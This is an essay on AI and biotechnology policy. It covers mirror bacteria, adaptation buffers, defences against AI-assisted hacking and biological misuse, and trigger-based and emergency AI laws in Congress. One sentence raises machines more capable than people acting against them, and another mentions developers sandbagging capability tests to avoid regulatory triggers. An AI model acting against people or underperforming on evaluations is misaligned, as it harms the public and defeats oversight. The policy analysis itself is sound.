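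Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial organism built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it, and the microbes that normally eat bacteria might not be able to digest it.

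Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to make such cells, publicly called on others not to create them. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, reports that scientists around the world have begun to consider the question.

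The warning has had some effect. Nineteen months after the scientists' call, a footnote in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) included the creation of mirror organisms in the research that the US government will no longer fund. But no government had passed a law against creating them by September 2026, and 虎嗅网 describes scientists as divided over whether to ban it now.

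Scientists disagree less about making a mirror organism than about the research that might lead to it. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that almost everyone opposes making one. But individual mirror molecules can't reproduce, and they could be useful as medicines. Banning all work on these molecules would prevent that use, while banning only the finished organism would let scientists complete every step except the last. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a ban and others would be content with heavy restrictions.

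This is a good time to regulate mirror bacteria. A law that took as long as the EU AI Act, which went from proposal to enforcement in 63 months, would be ready in half the shortest time Glickstein expects. No company sells mirror bacteria or depends on them. Regulators would also learn little about the main danger by waiting, because the only direct way to find out whether a mirror bacterium would spread is to make one. Scientists learned that recombinant DNA was mostly safe through careful experiments, but they can't safely do the same with mirror bacteria.

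AI developers rarely have this much notice. Chemists can estimate how far away a mirror cell is because they can see which parts are still missing. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI model that can help build a weapon. Anthropic's 2024 warning came about eighteen months before its model showed dangerous hacking skills, and companies were already publishing weaker models that many businesses wanted to use. An early ban is easiest when people can foresee a specific danger and nobody yet benefits from what causes it, as with the treaties on Antarctica and the seabed.

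### A sequence and a set of weights

The genetic sequence of a virus is a short file. Scientists published the full sequence of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and anyone can copy it for free. The July 2026 policy bars federal money for recreating extinct pathogens such as this one, but no rule can withdraw the sequence, just as no rule can withdraw published model weights.

A published genetic sequence does nothing by itself. To use it, someone has to obtain the DNA, equip a laboratory and carry out difficult procedures, and a government can interfere with each of these steps long after publication. DNA screening began years late but can still help, because every new attempt requires new material. By contrast, someone who downloads a model that is good at hacking needs only a computer and a target.

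The difference is smaller when the danger from a model is biological. A person who gets advice from an open-weight model still needs the same DNA and laboratory as a person with a textbook. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, access to models did not significantly help novices complete the work. Screening applies to everyone who orders DNA, whichever model they used and whether or not its developer could monitor them, so it is one of the few rules that could reduce the biological risk from weights that are already public. If Amodei is right that defences against a new virus would take years, screening matters a great deal because it could stop some attacks before they start.

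However, these barriers can weaken. Better models can correct a novice's mistakes, automated laboratories can replace some practical skill, and cheaper machines can let people make what they once had to order from a supplier. A sequence that seemed safe enough to publish in 2005, when few people could have used it, becomes more dangerous as the barriers weaken. Published weights have a similar problem. When a model is released, testers can measure what it helps people do, but they can't test it with the tools people will have five years later.

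## Preparing defences and writing laws with triggers

DNA screening can reduce the danger from models whose weights are already public, and some researchers want much more of AI policy to focus on defences like this. They accept that dangerous abilities will spread, and they want governments to build defences before that happens. Others would pass a law early but have its heavier duties begin only when tests or incidents show they are needed. Neither group thinks governments must choose between regulating fast and waiting for evidence.

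### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the period between the first appearance of a capability and its wide availability. During the buffer, officials know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Each year's best AI model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that.

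A government therefore has to deal with only a few companies to watch the frontier, but it has to watch more people every year if it wants to keep everyone from getting an AI with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Toner imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in a large enough plot of land would be enough. Inspectors would have to watch landowners as well as enrichment plants, and inspections would become more intrusive and less effective.

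Toner criticises Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips and guarding weights. Toner is equally critical of open-source advocates who show that permanent restriction would fail and stop there, because the danger would remain and somebody would have to prepare for it.

A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, which Toner supports as a temporary measure, or by improving forecasts so that defenders can start sooner. If evaluators could tell three months ahead that a closed model was about to gain an ability, and an open-weight model matched it four months after the closed model's release, defenders would have seven months instead of four.

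Toner does not promise that this will be enough. Several threats might arrive together, or the repairs might take longer than the buffer lasts. The argument also covers only people who misuse AI. Societies have often adapted to criminals with better tools, but they have never faced machines that are more capable than people and act against them.

### Reducing the harm from abilities that have spread

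To identify where defences could go, Bernardi and colleagues divide the route to harm into five steps: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Rules on training and release act on the first two steps. They define adaptation as reducing the expected damage without changing which abilities exist or who has them, and they divide it into three types.

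| Type | What it reduces | Against attacks on infrastructure | Against a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | Better detection of intruders, agreements to prosecute them abroad | Screening of DNA orders |
| Defence | Initial harm | AI tools for defenders, networks for sharing warnings | Protective equipment, early detection of outbreaks |
| Remedy | Wider damage | Spare systems, plans for rapid repair, compensation | Fast production of vaccines and treatments |

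The effects of the three types multiply. Expected harm is roughly

(people with the ability) × (chance that each misuses it) × (chance that an attempt succeeds) × (damage per success).

Diffusion raises the first number, and the three types of adaptation lower the others. If each type cuts its number by a third, harm falls to (2/3)³, or about 30% of what it would have been. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one barrier is more likely to get past the next.

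Defences also change the earlier comparison between acting early and waiting. In that example, a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, and an early rule that prevented half of it was the better choice. If defences cut the harm to 50, the two choices are equally good, and if they cut it to 30, waiting is better (ignoring the cost of the defences). Defences also work against models from any country, including those whose developers are beyond the reach of local law.

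Kapoor and Narayanan would make resilience the main policy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that restricting models makes society brittle, because protection then depends on a few companies never failing. They also don't expect much from safeguards inside a model, since the model usually lacks the context to judge a request. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketing department or a fraudster, so an email filter is better placed to stop phishing than the model that wrote the text. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

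This argument is persuasive where an attack has to pass through something that defenders control, such as a mail server or a DNA supplier. It is less persuasive where a single successful attack would be catastrophic, because resilience partly means recovering from attacks and learning from them.

### Early access and the attacks of autumn 2026

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access for defenders, is the clearest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) quotes a report that the model had already found "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. The buffer lasted about four months, until Z.ai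 published GLM-5.3 in August.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

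The defences exist and mostly work, which is fairly good news for people who want to rely on defence. But many organisations had not put them in place despite months of warning. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

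Glasswing probably addressed a different part of the problem. It helped skilled teams find unknown flaws in major software, but the autumn's victims mostly needed ordinary precautions, such as installing updates promptly. Early access doesn't help a small hospital that hasn't installed last year's fixes. Some attackers also used resold access to closed models, so part of the rise did not depend on open weights.

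Defence becomes more demanding when attacks are easier to launch and their number rises, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose good practice stops 95% of attacks and 60% of organisations follow it. Out of 100 attacks spread evenly among the organisations, 43 succeed. If the number of attacks rises to 800, 344 succeed. To bring that back down to 43, more than 99% of organisations would have to follow good practice. The figures are invented, but they suggest that total damage can grow even when good practice would have stopped almost every attack.

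Kapoor and Narayanan often argue that organisations adopt AI slowly, which gives society time to adjust. The events of the autumn fit their view that the attacks would be manageable. But slow adoption is a problem when organisations have to defend themselves, because criminal gangs can adopt AI without procurement delays.

### Whether biology allows the same approach

Most of the biological defences on Toner's list take longer to put in place than a buffer of four to seven months allows. The DNA screening rules that the White House issued in November 2026 take full effect eleven months later, not counting the years of argument beforehand. New vaccines may take even longer. Work on biological defences therefore has to start on the basis of a forecast, because it is too late once a closed model clearly shows the ability.

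In 2025, Toner thought the forecast was already clear for one ability, helping novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. On that view, the buffer began more than two years before the new screening rules take full effect. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found a weak effect, which suggests the buffer has been longer than people feared, but nobody knows when it ends.

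Biological defences also have to meet a higher standard than defences against hacking. Preventing nearly all hacking attacks leaves a manageable number of expensive incidents. But even if each biological attempt had only a 1% chance of causing a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic after 100 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Attempts are rare, which helps a great deal but also gives defenders little practice. The NCSC could see in two months which precautions were failing, while biologists have to rely on exercises and on test orders sent to DNA suppliers.

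Preparing for biological attacks is worthwhile even if no terrorist ever uses AI, because stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs would all be useful in a natural outbreak. But preparation can't replace control over the release of models as fully in biology as it might in hacking.

### Laws that begin on evidence

A trigger is a condition fixed in advance, such as a test result, that brings a rule into force. The legislature debates, drafts and passes the rule before it binds anyone. Officials then run the tests, and the rule takes effect when a result crosses the agreed threshold. By then, most of the rule-making delay is over.

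Suppose a law had been written to take effect once any model completed the British institute's simulated attack on a company network. Developers would then have needed a regulator's approval to publish the weights of any model that could do the same. Mythos Preview would have triggered the law in April 2026, so it would have been in force when Kimi K3 completed the attack in July, although no Western regulator could easily have enforced it against a Chinese developer. Legislators would also have had to decide in advance whether one success in several runs was enough to count, because Kimi K3 completed the attack in only one of its ten runs.

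An automatic trigger of this kind is quick and predictable. Letting an official decide whether the condition holds copes better with surprises but leaves more room for error and favouritism. The American telecommunications agency's 2024 plan was weaker than either, since its warning signs would only have prompted officials to consider acting.

Emergency powers are the usual form of the second type. The House bill that followed the Hugging Face break-in would give the Department of Homeland Security such a power, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, another House bill of July 2026, set out a more detailed procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*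 (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a rapid hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

Expiry dates like these force officials to keep justifying their orders. They suit closed models because if an order lapses too soon, a new one can switch the model off again. But if the developer published the model's weights on the day the order lapsed, no later order could undo that. A law could deal with this by requiring a decision on publication before the order expires, or by making the developer give several weeks' notice before releasing the weights.

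Triggers and emergency orders depend on officials knowing what a model can do, which they often learn from the developer. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The July version of FRONTIER would require reports on such risks at the federal level. Officials can then learn of an ability months before the public does, while only the developer has the weights.

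### Building the regulator first

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy rules for now and build up the ability to regulate well later. Their recommendations include confidential reports to a federal agency, audits, protection for whistleblowers, more government testing, security standards for model weights and much faster hiring of experts. They think this work takes years, so a government that waits until the need is obvious will start too late.

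"Radical" refers to how much they would spend. They argue that if AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, a measure is worth paying for even if there is a 95% chance that the money will be wasted. They are much less willing to accept harm to innovation. One of their examples of a measure that imposes little burden is a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which they say would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months.

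Winter and Bullock distrust detailed early laws because legislators have been bad at predicting technology. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping just before personal computers made most of it irrelevant. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing the bill, DeepSeek apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its R1 model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

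Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills passed by Congress became law in 2023. They cite this as a reason not to override state laws before a federal one exists, but it is equally a reason to doubt that Congress will act quickly once the new agency reports a danger. Until Congress acted, officials would know about the danger but have no legal power to stop the weights being published. Laws with triggers would give them that power without waiting for Congress, and Winter and Bullock do recommend conditional rules of this kind. They left broader emergency powers off their list because they fear abuse.

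### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview persuaded Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to work with the Republican Jay Obernolte on one of them. The text of their bill, FRONTIER, is dated 22 July, fifteen weeks after Anthropic announced the model. That is quick for a legislature, but GLM-5.3 came out the next month. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not yet formally supported the new version.

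Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with a third. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

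| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | The government, by refusing approval | The commerce secretary, by temporary order (July version) |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Approval needed for each advanced model | No |
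| When the duties apply | Emergency orders almost at once, most other duties after 18 months | Before a model's release | Main rules due within 180 days (July version) |

The sponsors disagree most about who should do the testing. Stan reports the same dispute among senators working on a separate draft, where the Democrat Amy Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* argues for private verifiers because they have more expertise and capacity than the government, compete with one another, and can change their methods without a new law. But under the July text the developer hires the verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to favour the developer. To address this, the drafters asked for rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly official report on the verifiers' independence.

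Government testers don't depend on the developer for business, but Winter and Bullock say governments are struggling badly to recruit them. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much government money as its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

For campaigners, FRONTIER's main weakness is that it sets no binding standards. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate that the government must set mandatory safety standards because companies can't be trusted to write their own. SAFE comes closest to what they asked for. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

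SAFE's timetable is a serious problem. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. At the pace seen in hacking abilities, open-weight developers could complete two and a half to four and a half rounds of catching up in those 18 months. Some of the delay is justified, since the EU ran into trouble with high-risk systems when duties were due before the standards were ready. But a duty to report dangerous abilities needs little preparation and could begin much sooner than a duty to pass a government test.

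SAFE also introduces its powers in an awkward order. Officials could halt a model almost at once, but for a year and a half they would lack most of the systems meant to help them decide when to do so. Winter and Bullock recommend nearly the reverse, with information first and strong powers later. SAFE's sequence can be defended because an emergency order is the only part of the bill that could stop a dangerous release in 2027. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a targeted power for serious and immediate dangers.

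The executive branch can act faster than Congress can pass any of the bills. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They add that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

### How a trigger can fail

Any test used as a trigger will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The test would flag 18 dangerous models and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false. A regulator that banned every flagged model would soon lose public support.

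Requiring a positive result on a second, independent test of the same quality would flag about 16 dangerous models and 2 or 3 harmless ones. Most alarms would then be real, but almost 4 of the 20 dangerous models would get through, twice as many as with one test. That may be acceptable for a closed model, which the developer can still withdraw, but not for open weights, which can't be withdrawn once published. It would make sense to let one positive result delay publication for a few weeks and require stronger evidence for a lasting ban.

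Developers can also avoid setting off a trigger. They might do little to draw out a model's best performance during the test, or train it just below a threshold. The July version of FRONTIER covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so by Epoch AI's rough estimate it would not have covered GPT-5. The bill would let the regulator raise that threshold by rule but not lower it. This protects small companies from a gradual expansion of regulation, but dangerous abilities are appearing in models that need less computation each year.

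A trigger may also go off too late because of how the law defines the danger. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The catastrophe has to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition fits an agent attacking a power grid, but it is harder to apply to weights that a developer will publish on Friday and somebody may misuse two years later. The regulator could argue that publication, which is irreversible, is impending even if the deaths are not, but a judge might disagree.

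Under another clause, a model's help with a weapon counts only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". After one open-weight model has offered such help, a developer could argue that the next one adds nothing and should be exempt. This argument would often be sound, but if the second model were easier to use or more reliable, the clause might protect a release that increased the risk.

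Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues more generally that recent proposals from California and Congress don't make clear what evidence would justify a shutdown or whether anyone has ever tested the procedure. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the July bill relies heavily on a new under secretary of commerce but creates the position in a single line among the definitions.

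### Who holds the power

Officials can also use a power meant for emergencies to punish a company or help its rivals. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, in which they think the government abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime. The courts have not settled the matter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a security risk was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law.

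The people who judge the evidence can come under pressure too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety, which is supposed to be independent, had received requests to report informally to a White House office. The reason may be innocent, such as coordination, but a trigger does not prevent favouritism if officials who want a particular result can pressure the testers. Private verifiers and tests that outsiders can repeat have some advantage here.

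FRONTIER's July text has the most careful protections. It puts the burden of proof on the government, allows appeals and sends every order to Congress. Any federal official who wanted to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk would have to use the bill's emergency procedure. Under that rule, the secretary could not have issued the June 2026 order to Anthropic on those grounds without giving a written basis and stating the conditions for lifting it.

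The same clause would make any mistake in the definitions more serious. If a dangerous release fell outside them, officials could not use an older power to stop it on those grounds. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes a similar complaint about a bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn. He thinks it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. A law that defines when the government may act also rules out action in other cases, so a legislature that sets the trigger too high can end up with less control than if it had passed nothing.
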